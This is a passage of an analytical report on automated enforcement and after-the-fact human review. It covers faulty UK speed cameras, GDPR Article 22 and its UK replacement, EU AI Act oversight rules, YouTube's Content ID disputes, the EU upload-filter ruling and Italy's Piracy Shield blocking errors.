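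There were reasons to cancel everything at once. Prosecutors could hardly rely on cameras they knew to be faulty, and a speeding prosecution generally has to begin within six months of the offence, which left little time to sort the cases. But National Highways picked out 2,650 errors from 6 million activations, so sorting was possible. If National Highways had begun in January, the police might have had a reliable list by the autumn and kept most of the valid cases.

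The pause in enforcement also had a downside. It risked more than Australia's pause in benefit cancellations, because speed cameras are there to prevent crashes. They had been recording about 3,400 activations a day, which would come to more than a million in the thirteen months after the halt. Not all of those would have led to penalties. National Highways also paid for extra traffic patrols, and the police used mobile and average-speed cameras. Ames adds that smart motorways depend on drivers obeying the signs, including the red X that closes a lane. The same cameras can enforce that sign.

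### The Westall review and the end of type approval

Alexander ordered the review in January 2026. The Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) sets out its terms. The department called the review independent. Westall was independent of National Highways, but not of the ministers who had kept the fault quiet for two months. She was a non-executive director of the department, which also supplied her staff and received weekly progress updates.

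The government published Westall's report on 17 November 2026. The Daily Mail, which Ames quotes, says ministers had been holding it since July. Westall identified ten missed opportunities between the first warning and the public announcement. She found that National Highways had made wrong assumptions about the cause and scale of the problem, used too little data, failed to listen to some people and not followed its own crisis procedures. She concluded that its senior leaders had not taken charge "as swiftly and decisively" as they should have. She also criticised the company's limited understanding of its technology, which may help explain why it was so slow to see that a fault on one motorway could exist on others with the same cameras.

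On the same day, Madders announced that testing had uncovered a possible second fault, also from the 2019 upgrade, in how the cameras activate in certain circumstances. More thorough testing of the upgrade might have found both faults before any driver received a penalty.

The Home Office then revoked the cameras' type approval, so they could no longer be used to catch speeding drivers (Jervis 2026, *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*). Type approval is a check made before cameras are used, but withdrawing it is a strong remedy afterwards because it stops every penalty from the device at once. AutoSpies says the fault affected 154 of the 400 cameras of this model, while Ames believes there were only 154 in total.

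Madders said ministers would not accept even "a hypothetical risk" that some drivers could be wrongly prosecuted. No camera could meet that standard if it were taken literally. A more practical justification is that the upgrade had by then produced one proven fault and one suspected fault, and National Highways still had no tested repair for the proven fault after a year of work.

The supplier, Verra Mobility, faced the clearest consequence. National Highways had bought the system on condition that it kept its type approval, so it ended the contract for using the cameras in enforcement and began considering its legal options. Nick Harris, the chief executive of National Highways, had announced his resignation in January, shortly after the review began. Ames suggests the two were connected but gives no evidence.

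The terms of Westall's review ruled out deciding liability or blaming any individual. They covered how National Highways had checked its suppliers' work, but not the Home Office's approval of the cameras or the police checks on each case.

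## European and British law on decisions made wholly by machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018, sets a general rule on when an organisation may make an important decision about someone without human involvement. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it with a more permissive system in February 2026. The EU's 2024 AI Act, which does not bind Britain, also requires human oversight of some AI systems and restricts live facial recognition by police.

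### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan or cancelling their benefits would normally count. The EU's Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects.

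There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate the whole decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side of the case, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, also need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

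The general rule requires a human to take part before the decision is made, while the exceptions allow a human to review it afterwards, often only if the person affected asks. An organisation normally has a month to respond to such a request. Article 22 does not suspend the decision in the meantime, so someone refused a loan may lose the house they wanted to buy before a human reviews the refusal.

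A decision still counts as fully automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if a person simply approves everything. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A Dutch parking officer who judges an image in three seconds might not meet that standard. Police and prosecutors come under a separate EU directive, which also restricts fully automated decisions but lets national law authorise them.

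### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice had to determine who makes a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

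In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score from SCHUFA, a credit agency, was low. The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

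Credit scoring can still be lawful after the ruling, since national legislation can authorise it. The German court doubted that the relevant German statute was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that question to it. The Court of Justice also set no threshold for "strongly". A lender that refuses 98 per cent of applicants with low scores is probably covered, but one that refuses 60 per cent is a harder case. Nobody can tell which kind a lender is unless it records how often its staff depart from the score.

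### Britain's move to permission with safeguards

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Data protection and electronic privacy reform* (2026) describes the change as a shift from "can't, unless…" to "can, so long as…". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

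A phone company that wants software to cut off customers it suspects of fraud must fit the decision into one of the three exceptions under the GDPR. In Britain, it can now rely on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud, unless the customers' interests outweigh it. It must tell customers about the decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask, but it can do all of this after cutting off their service.

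According to Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026), the old restrictions largely survive for sensitive data. A company that used health records to decide whom to cut off would still need explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a later government could change the reach of the rules without a new Act.

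Under the police rules, police can withhold notice of an automated decision if, for example, telling the person would damage an investigation, but they must then have a human reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This after-the-fact review is an unusual safeguard because it does not depend on the affected person complaining, unlike the rights that British law gives a phone customer.

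Ministers argued that the old rule was confusing and too narrow, and that it discouraged organisations from using automation that could save money and improve services. They said the safeguards would still protect people. Civil liberties groups, including Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group, objected that the reform leaves individuals to find and contest errors, and said organisations should have to justify automation first. The low appeal rates in American health insurance support this objection.

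The reform improves on Article 22 in one respect, because its safeguards cover every significant automated decision under the general data protection rules. Article 22 guarantees human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or consent, and leaves the legislature to set the safeguards for decisions authorised by law. How much protection people lose also depends on how good the human checks were under the old rule. English police officers examined every speeding case from the faulty motorway cameras and still could not see the error.

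British organisations do not yet have settled guidance on what the safeguards require in practice. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance. Since 19 June, organisations have had to handle complaints about their use of personal data, according to the business guide *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

Mondaq's *UK data protection and privacy reform goes live* reports that the British government held back from a sweeping overhaul because it feared losing the EU's approval for data transfers to Britain. The European Commission had examined the changes to automated decisions as part of its review of that approval.

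### The EU's own proposal

The Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It would have replaced the right with a statement that fully automated decisions are allowed under the three exceptions. It would also have made the contract exception easier to use. At present, a bank with staff who could assess loans may struggle to show that automating the decision is "necessary". Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even if a human could make the decision.

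The first draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the change. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign network, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But in April the country chairing the talks brought the change back in a softer form, which the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains. This version kept the prohibition and the right, and moved the point about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the law. The draft of 21 May, in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept that point and added that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

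The member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Article 22 continues to apply as it stands until a new law takes effect.

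If the contract clarification becomes law, European law will move somewhat closer to British law. A bank could automate all its loan decisions even if it employed people who could make them. An applicant would still have the right to human intervention, but could use it only after being refused.

### Two kinds of human control in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The high-risk list includes systems for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

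The human oversight requirement in the EU's AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each act. A benefits office could comply by having someone monitor the system with the power to intervene, even if nobody saw most decisions before they went out. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

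Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lets police use live facial recognition in public places only if national law allows it, and only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In a justified emergency, police can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.

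The authorisation covers the search, not each match it produces. If cameras scan 50,000 people and wrongly match one in 10,000, a properly authorised search will still produce five false matches. The judge cannot catch these, so the officers who receive them must do so. Article 5 therefore also forbids any decision based solely on the system's output if it has an adverse legal effect.

In an emergency, the 24-hour limit applies to the request, but the Act sets no deadline for the answer. Deleting the results after a refusal prevents police from using them again, but it can't undo a stop and search that has already happened. Officers may still be more careful about starting a search if they know a judge will later examine it. Bovens described this advance effect of accountability, and it works here because the review is compulsory.

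Article 5's restrictions have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them in a separate amendment, in force since July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed by their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

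### Whether the human check works

Article 22 and Article 14 both rely on a person noticing when the machine is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, makes this less likely. Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong.

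| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The comparison does not show how well the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. Mammograms are also harder to judge than many enforcement cases, so the percentages do not apply directly to decisions about fines or benefits.

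The loss per error at which checking every act breaks even depends heavily on the share of errors that reviewers catch. The earlier calculation used a rate of 75 per cent, which gave a threshold of about 217. At 46 per cent the threshold would rise to about 354, and at 20 per cent to about 815.

Reviewers may also spot an error but have little reason to correct it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system not designed to do so, and some received none. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A reviewer who works for the enforcer may share the priorities the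 software was built to serve.

It is difficult to detect weak human review from agreement rates alone. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. Officers may have been approving the recommendations without thought, but perfect reviewers would also have agreed with the system 95 per cent of the time if it was right that often. The auditor needs to know whether officers disagreed when the system was wrong.

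Organisations can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some and counting how many they find. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into luggage scans. The EDPS recommends this technique to keep reviewers alert and give them immediate feedback. It also recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time, train them on examples of the system's failures, and protect them from punishment for overriding it. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and a second person can check important decisions. Outside auditors should test whether these measures work.

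The EDPS is more doubtful about sampling, because sampling finds errors only after they have harmed people and may miss faults that affect small groups. These are good reasons not to replace a prior check with sampling when the harm is irreversible, but weaker reasons not to use sampling to measure how well the prior check works. A sample of approved decisions can reveal the errors that reviewers let through. The EDPS still suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence in its answer is low.

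### One tax notice in eleven legal systems

Legal systems differ in what happens after a person challenges an automated decision. De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* (2026) uses an invented case to compare eleven of them, including the EU itself, the United States and China. In that case, an algorithm that searches for tax fraud sends someone a demand for more tax and a penalty. The notice gives no reason except that the algorithm produced it, although the person's income and tax were the same as the year before.

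The taxpayer could get the decision annulled almost everywhere, but on different grounds. Italian, Spanish, Dutch and British courts would object mainly to the missing reasons. German and Estonian courts would look for evidence that the demand was correct. An American court might find the decision arbitrary, whereas the Michigan cases were decided on the right to a hearing.

The route to court and the court's powers also vary:

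| Country | Review by the tax authority before court | What the court can do |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | None | Make a new decision itself |
| France | Compulsory | Cancel or reduce the tax |
| Germany | Compulsory | Annul the decision and set the correct tax |
| Netherlands | Compulsory | Order the authority to decide again, with instructions |
| United Kingdom | Compulsory attempt to settle | Quash the decision and declare what the law requires |

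Compulsory review can spare the taxpayer a lawsuit, and De Bellis reports that Dutch scholars see it as a way to catch errors in automated systems early. Dutch municipalities, however, cancelled wrongful parking charges for years without fixing their causes. If a court can only send the case back, the authority also gets another chance to justify the same result with better reasons.

Some countries limit what an agency may automate. Since 2017 Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions only where the official has no discretion, according to Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*. Under such a rule, Australia's automatic benefit cancellations would have ended the day the 2022 amendment took effect, because it changed "must" to "may". Estonia allows automation only if a computer can verify every condition for the decision. A parking system that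 cannot tell whether a driver is unloading a van would have trouble meeting that test.

China forbids decisions that burden people if they rely on technology alone, and requires legal and technical review of the electronic equipment that authorities use to gather evidence of offences. The review resembles British type approval. Chinese citizens have a legal right to transparency, but Ferrari Zumbini found no case in which one had obtained information about a public authority's algorithm in court.

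European taxpayers may not get to see the algorithm either. French law normally gives people access to the source code behind decisions about them, but makes an exception for preventing offences, which covers tax fraud. De Bellis thinks the AI Act would not help, because its high-risk list excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Governments argue that people could evade detection if they knew how the algorithm worked. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the exact warning signs secret, but not for refusing to give reasons to someone already accused.

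In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague declared invalid the legislation behind SyRI, a government program that combined personal data to identify people at risk of committing welfare fraud. The court declined to order the release of SyRI's risk model, but held that without this information it could not determine whether the intrusion into private life was proportionate. The claimants included the Dutch trade union federation. Dutch law lets an association sue over a collective interest it was set up to promote, so the case could challenge the whole system instead of one person's result. According to De Bellis, a similar association would probably have no standing in France, Germany, Britain or China.

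## Copyright filters and site blocking

On YouTube, a program called Content ID compares uploaded videos with recordings that copyright owners have supplied. When it finds a match, it can block the video or send the video's advertising income to the copyright owner. In Italy, copyright owners report illegal football streams to a state platform called Piracy Shield, and internet providers must block the reported addresses within 30 minutes. In both systems, a private company makes the accusation and nobody independent checks it before it takes effect. European and American courts have considered whether being able to complain afterwards is enough when someone has been stopped from publishing.

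### How Content ID claims a video

A rights holder gives YouTube a reference file, such as a song or an episode of a television show. YouTube's Content ID software turns the file into a digital fingerprint and scans uploaded videos for the same pattern. If part of a video matches, Content ID makes a claim on it and applies the option the rights holder chose in advance, which is to block the video, run adverts on it and collect the income, or only track its audience. YouTube reports that 99.6 per cent of claims in the second half of 2023 were automatic. Rights holders made the rest by hand, for videos the software had missed.

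Rights holders chose to earn income from more than 90 per cent of the Content ID claims made in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. But a claim blocks any short vertical video of one to three minutes, whatever the rights holder chose, according to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*. A claim usually affects only the video, not the uploader's account.

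YouTube checks videos during upload, so uploaders often learn of a match before they publish. They can cut out the matching part, accept the claim or dispute it. A dispute goes to the claimant, who has 30 days to release the claim or reinstate it. If the claimant reinstates it, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to release the claim or file a legal request to remove the video. A removal can put a copyright strike on the uploader's account. As a last step, the uploader can file a counter notification, which is a legal request to restore the video. YouTube then restores it unless the claimant shows within ten business days that it has gone to court. Since September 2022, eligible uploaders whose videos are blocked have been able to skip the dispute and appeal directly.

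On YouTube, a claim lapses if the claimant does not answer a dispute or an appeal in time. Michigan's MiDAS and the Australian benefit system, by contrast, penalised the accused person for not replying. YouTube also holds the advertising income during a dispute and pays it to the winner, so a dispute about money works like a suspensive appeal. If a video is blocked, however, later payment cannot restore the audience it lost.

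The weakness of this procedure is that the claimant judges its own claim. YouTube says it cannot determine who owns a work or holds a licence because it is not a court. That is fair, but it means that nobody independent reviews an uploader's case until it leaves Content ID.

### When the reference file is wrong

A single faulty reference file can produce thousands of wrongful claims. YouTube describes a news channel that supplied footage of a Mars rover as a reference file, although the American space agency NASA had released the footage for anyone to use. Content ID then made claims for the news channel against everyone who had used the footage, including NASA. The software had matched the footage correctly, but the news channel did not own it.

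Some people exploit this weakness deliberately. Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, performs songs that are in the public domain, but she owns her recordings of them. In March 2026 someone using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded videos through a music distributor, Vydia, and used them to claim several of Campbell's own videos. YouTube told her that she was now sharing her income with the "copyright owners" of the music. Roy LaManna, Vydia's founder, suggested that the claimant had noticed her recordings were missing from the databases that distributors use for fingerprints, and had registered them first. Vydia released the claims and banned the user, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026).

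LaManna added that only 0.02 per cent of Vydia's more than 6 million claims had been found invalid. That is about 1,200 claims, not counting any undiscovered errors.

YouTube can correct the source of such errors. A team uses software and manual checks to look for suspicious reference files, and asks the rights holder to explain or fix them. If the rights holder does not respond, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim that came from it. This review of the system helps even uploaders who never complained. The Dutch municipalities that cancelled parking charges one at a time had no similar process.

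### What a low dispute rate shows

Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before. Only 4,454 rights holders actively used it, yet it accounted for 99.5 per cent of all copyright actions on YouTube. According to TorrentFreak, uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51 per cent, and won 67 per cent of those disputes. They cleared about 8.7 million claims at this first stage, or one in every 290 of all claims made. Uploaders who lost a dispute and appealed won three-quarters of their appeals.

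YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023 show how quickly cases drop out along the way:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes the uploader won | 2,775,188 |
| Appeals, including those that skipped the dispute stage | 179,008 |
| Appeals the uploader won | 97,175 |
| Removals after a failed appeal | 13,486 |
| Counter notifications | 2,996 |

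Of the uploaders who lost a dispute, only 6 per cent appealed. Fewer than 1 per cent of counter notifications led to a lawsuit. If that rate held for the 2,996 counter notifications in the table, fewer than 30 out of a billion claims went to court.

The low dispute rate shows that most uploaders put up with most claims, often for good reason. Someone who sets holiday pictures to a hit song knows the song belongs to somebody else, and loses nothing if the label puts adverts on the video. But as with the insurance refusals that patients never appealed, the figure cannot show how many undisputed claims were correct. It also leaves out anyone who removed a lawful quotation during upload to avoid a claim.

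The 67 per cent success rate includes claims that lapsed because the claimant never answered the dispute, so it does not mean that claimants admitted error in two-thirds of disputes. A rights holder facing thousands of disputes over a few cents each might sensibly ignore them all, even the ones it would win.

Fear probably keeps some people from disputing copyright claims. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We learn through mistakes*, interviewed social media creators about copyright moderation. Most of them censored themselves, avoided certain material or changed their work before posting it, because they expected punishment and felt unable to appeal. The interviews don't show how common this is among all uploaders, but they offer a reason other than guilt why people don't dispute claims. The EFF, an American digital rights group, argued in 2021 that unhappy creators cannot leave YouTube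 because it has no real rival.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from similar numbers. *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post on the first data release in 2021, was subtitled "Overblocking is real". A later post from the same publisher, *YouTube's Transparency Report (July 2023 – December 2023)*, found that the data did not substantiate fears of overblocking, though it accepted that even advanced software could not fully protect users. They disagree because the first post emphasizes the millions of claims that uploaders overturned, while the second emphasizes that these are a small share of all claims.

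YouTube points out that uploaders dispute manual claims more than twice as often as automatic ones, 0.97 per cent against 0.42 per cent. That might mean the software is more accurate than people, or that people are left with the harder cases, since they only make claims on videos the software missed.

*Out of Tune*, by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, tested Content ID directly, so its results don't depend on who chooses to complain. They uploaded several thousand private videos and recorded which ones Content ID claimed. It claimed 45 per cent of the videos it should have left alone, which they attribute to "copyright trolls" who register music that isn't theirs. It also missed 45 per cent of the videos it should have claimed. The matching technology was advanced, and they mostly blame YouTube's rules about who gets access to Content ID.

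The proportion of claims on YouTube that are wrong depends on what people upload, so the test does not show that it is 45 per cent. Suppose 900 of 1,000 videos contain music that someone is entitled to claim and 100 do not. At the error rates in the test, Content ID would make 495 correct claims and 45 wrong ones, so about 8 per cent of its claims would be wrong. If the videos were split evenly, 45 per cent of claims would be wrong. The test music may also have attracted more false claims than typical uploads do. But even 8 per cent is more than 20 times the share of claims that uploaders overturned through disputes in 2025.

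### Poland's case against upload filters

Before 2019, a platform in the EU could generally wait for a complaint before it removed an infringing upload. Article 17 of that year's copyright directive made large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they make their best efforts to get permission from rights holders and to keep out works that rights holders have identified. They must also remove infringing copies promptly after notice and make their best efforts to stop them from coming back.

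The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the duties to keep works off platforms, or the whole article if the Court could not separate those duties from the rest. Poland argued that a platform could fulfil them only by having software check everything before users published it. Boing Boing's *First detailed look at Poland's challenge to the EU Copyright Directive* (2019) quotes Poland's plea that such "preventive control mechanisms" undermined the essence of freedom of expression.

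The Parliament and the Council, which had adopted the directive, replied that the directive did not require filters and left platforms free to choose their methods. The Court agreed with Poland that the directive required filters in practice, because nobody at the hearing could name an alternative to automatic filtering for platforms that receive enormous numbers of uploads. The directive therefore restricted expression, even though private companies would operate the filters.

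The Court uses "prior review" to mean that software inspects an upload before publication. Nobody has to check the software's decision before it takes effect, so the filter itself counts as the enforcement in the sense used for the other cases here.

Blocking something before publication restricts speech more severely than penalising it afterwards. A newspaper that prints an unlawful article may have to pay damages, but its readers have seen the article and can judge the penalty for themselves. If a filter stops a video, only the uploader and the platform may ever know it existed. Delay can also cause harm that restoring the video doesn't undo. If a reviewer restores a parody of a candidate's speech a week after the election, the parody has already lost most of its purpose.

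Even so, the Court dismissed Poland's case in April 2022. Its press release, *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), explains that the directive contains the safeguards needed to make filtering compatible with freedom of expression. The most important is Article 17(7), under which the measures must not prevent people from publishing lawful content, including quotations, criticism and parody. On the Court's reading, platforms must achieve this result, whereas they need only make their best efforts to keep infringing works out. They therefore may not use a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones.

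Some governments wanted a different reading, under which a platform could block every match and leave people whose use was lawful to complain afterward. Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, who advised the Court, had rejected this in 2021 because it would put the burden on people who were within their rights, and many of them would not complain. The Court likewise treated the complaint procedure as an extra protection for mistakes that an accurate filter still makes. The procedure could not make up for a filter that routinely blocked lawful uploads.

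The Court set further limits. A platform only has to look for works about which rights holders have given it the relevant information. It cannot be required to block an upload if it would have to assess the content independently to tell whether it was unlawful. Some infringing videos will therefore stay up until a rights holder complains. Users must have access to the courts and to a fast complaint procedure with human review, in which rights holders must justify their requests.

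The judgment does not specify how many mistakes an "adequate" filter may make. A fingerprint can show that a video contains twenty seconds of a film, but not that a critic included the clip to discuss it. The Advocate General said that platforms should not use a filter where current technology produces a significant rate of wrongful blocks. This rule would be easier to enforce if platforms had to test their filters with lawful videos, as Bechtold and colleagues did.

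Germany's law on Article 17 makes the rights holder, rather than the uploader, wait while a complaint is decided. The law presumes an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of someone else's work, combines the extract with other material and keeps the extract short, up to 15 seconds for film or music. The platform has to leave the upload up until it has decided any complaint from the rights holder. Uploaders can also mark longer extracts as lawful and get the same treatment. Trusted rights holders, however, can have a video taken down at once if a person has checked it and the presumption is clearly wrong.

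### The American rule that a censor must go to court

The US Supreme Court dealt with blocking before publication in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film.

The Court overturned the conviction because of the procedure. If the board banned a film, the cinema had to start the court case, and the ban stayed in force while the case went on. In the one reported case that showed how long this took, the first ruling came after four months and final approval after six. The Court reasoned that a censor's job is to censor, so a board may be less responsive than a court to free expression. It also thought a cinema might have too little at stake in one film to fight for it, which is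 also why most drivers don't contest a parking charge.

Under *Freedman*, a censor must either license a film or go to court and prove that the Constitution does not protect it. Until the court rules, the state can hold back the film only for a short period fixed in advance, and the court must rule quickly. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court applied these requirements to customs seizures of allegedly obscene pictures, giving officers 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to decide.

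Both courts decided that complaints from the people silenced were not enough, but their solutions differ. The European Court of Justice requires filters to be accurate and lets the platform decide first. The American rule allows for mistakes by the censor and requires a judge to review each disputed ban. Courts can do that for a few hundred films a year, but no court could hear even the 12.8 million Content ID disputes from 2025. *Freedman* also does not apply to YouTube's own decisions, because the First Amendment restricts only governments. The last stage of YouTube's procedure resembles the *Freedman* rule, since YouTube restores the video unless the claimant goes to court, but very few uploaders get that far.

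A federal court in Pennsylvania applied similar principles to internet blocking in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004). A state law made internet providers block sites containing child sexual abuse material, and officials used it without giving the publishers notice or a chance to be heard. While blocking fewer than 400 such sites, the providers also cut off more than a million innocent ones, because many websites can share one numerical address. The court struck down the law. Shared addresses caused the same problem in Italy 20 years later.

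### Thirty minutes to block a stream

The Italian parliament unanimously approved Piracy Shield in July 2023, in Law 93/2023, and the platform began operating in February 2024. It belongs to AGCOM, the national communications regulator. Most of what outsiders know about how it operates comes from *90th Minute*, a 2025 measurement study by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues.

A copyright owner who finds an illegal stream submits a "ticket" with evidence and the addresses to block. These can be domain names, such as example.com, or IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. The platform stores the evidence, and internet providers pick up the ticket automatically and have 30 minutes to stop their customers from reaching the addresses. Neither AGCOM nor the providers assess the ticket first. The law makes the copyright owner responsible for the report's accuracy.

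Piracy Shield at first had no procedure for lifting a block. Since October 2024, the owner of a blocked address has been able to ask AGCOM to lift it within five days, but must show that nothing illegal is happening there. The accuser can get the block in half an hour, without a hearing. *Freedman* put the burden of going to court on the censor, whereas a Piracy Shield block remains if nobody acts.

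One of two mistakes that affected many people in the first year happened in February 2024, less than a month after the launch, when a copyright owner reported an IP address that belonged to Cloudflare. Cloudflare is a content delivery network, which stores copies of websites around the world so that they load quickly, and thousands of its customers can share one address. The block made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy.

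On the evening of Saturday 19 October 2024, another copyright owner reported drive.usercontent.google.com, a Google address that supports Google Drive and YouTube. Both services went down in Italy for several hours. Some providers' systems had stored the blocking instruction, so the effects continued into the next day. A person who read the name before passing it on could have caught the error in seconds, without legal training or a court hearing.

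Parliament changed the law the same month, partly in a way that made such harm more acceptable. The original law covered addresses whose "sole activity", as Sommese puts it in *Disrupting the Internet in the name of copyright*, was illegal football streaming. The new one covers addresses used "predominantly" for illegal purposes, without defining the word. If pirates account for most of the traffic at a shared address, the law now allows an innocent shop there to be blocked. The block is still a wrongful action, because the shop has broken no rule.

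### What the blocks hit

AGCOM does not publish the list of blocked addresses, so Sommese and colleagues used a list leaked on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They checked it against AGCOM's page for looking up single addresses and a similar page run by an Italian internet provider, and it proved accurate. The list contained almost all the IP addresses blocked at the time, 10,918 in total, and more than 42,000 domain names.

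Next, they looked for other websites at the same addresses, searching a database of 262 million domain names and a one-time scan of 1.8 billion more names taken from security certificates. They found that the IP blocks had disrupted hundreds of legitimate websites that had nothing to do with streaming. The true number could be higher, because the databases do not include every website. Ninety-four of the addresses still blocked were associated with Akamai, another large content delivery network.

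By 4 June 2025, AGCOM had lifted only 152 of the blocks on IP addresses, or 1.4 per cent. More than half of the domain names had been unblocked, but AGCOM seems to have released the oldest ones to make room on a platform originally built to hold 18,000 names.

Permanent blocks work poorly against pirates, who often rent IP addresses for a short time and move on once they are blocked. The address then goes to a new customer, who inherits the block. *Live-Event Blocking at Scale*, by Prado, Sommese and colleagues, contrasts supporters who point to the number of streams blocked with critics who worry about this kind of overblocking.

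Evidence on whether the blocks reduce piracy is mixed. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* (2024) reported on a study by Italian researchers that found some encouraging signs. Sommese and colleagues found that streamers avoided blocks by moving to new infrastructure, and concluded that the harm outweighs the intended benefits. That conclusion depends partly on how many viewers gave up illegal streams, which a count of blocked websites does not measure.

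APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) proposes remedies that include blocks that expire, faster unblocking, public reporting, and a preference for blocking domain names over IP addresses. Blocking by domain name would have prevented the Cloudflare incident but not the Google one, which was already a domain block.

### The argument from live sport

AGCOM argues that it needs to act without a court because a football match is over in about two hours. The broadcast loses nearly all its commercial value when the match ends, so a court order the next morning would be useless. Even a block imposed within 30 minutes can leave a quarter of the match unprotected. Suing the pirates afterwards rarely works either, because they are often anonymous, abroad and unable to pay. Difficulty in suing and inability to pay are two of the conditions under which Shavell's model favours control beforehand over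 liability. Spain's football league estimates that piracy costs it about €200 million a year. After the platform's first year, FAPAV, the Italian industry's anti-piracy federation, described its speed as encouraging, according to Piracy Monitor's *Italy*.

The timing of reports fits this argument, since copyright owners submitted 68 per cent of their tickets on Saturdays and Sundays, when most matches take place. That is a good reason to block a stream at eight in the evening without waiting for a judge, but not to keep the block in place on Monday, when AGCOM has time to look at the evidence. Chicago's poultry inspectors could also act first, but the owner could sue afterwards. The argument weakened in March 2025, when AGCOM extended the platform beyond football to films and television series.

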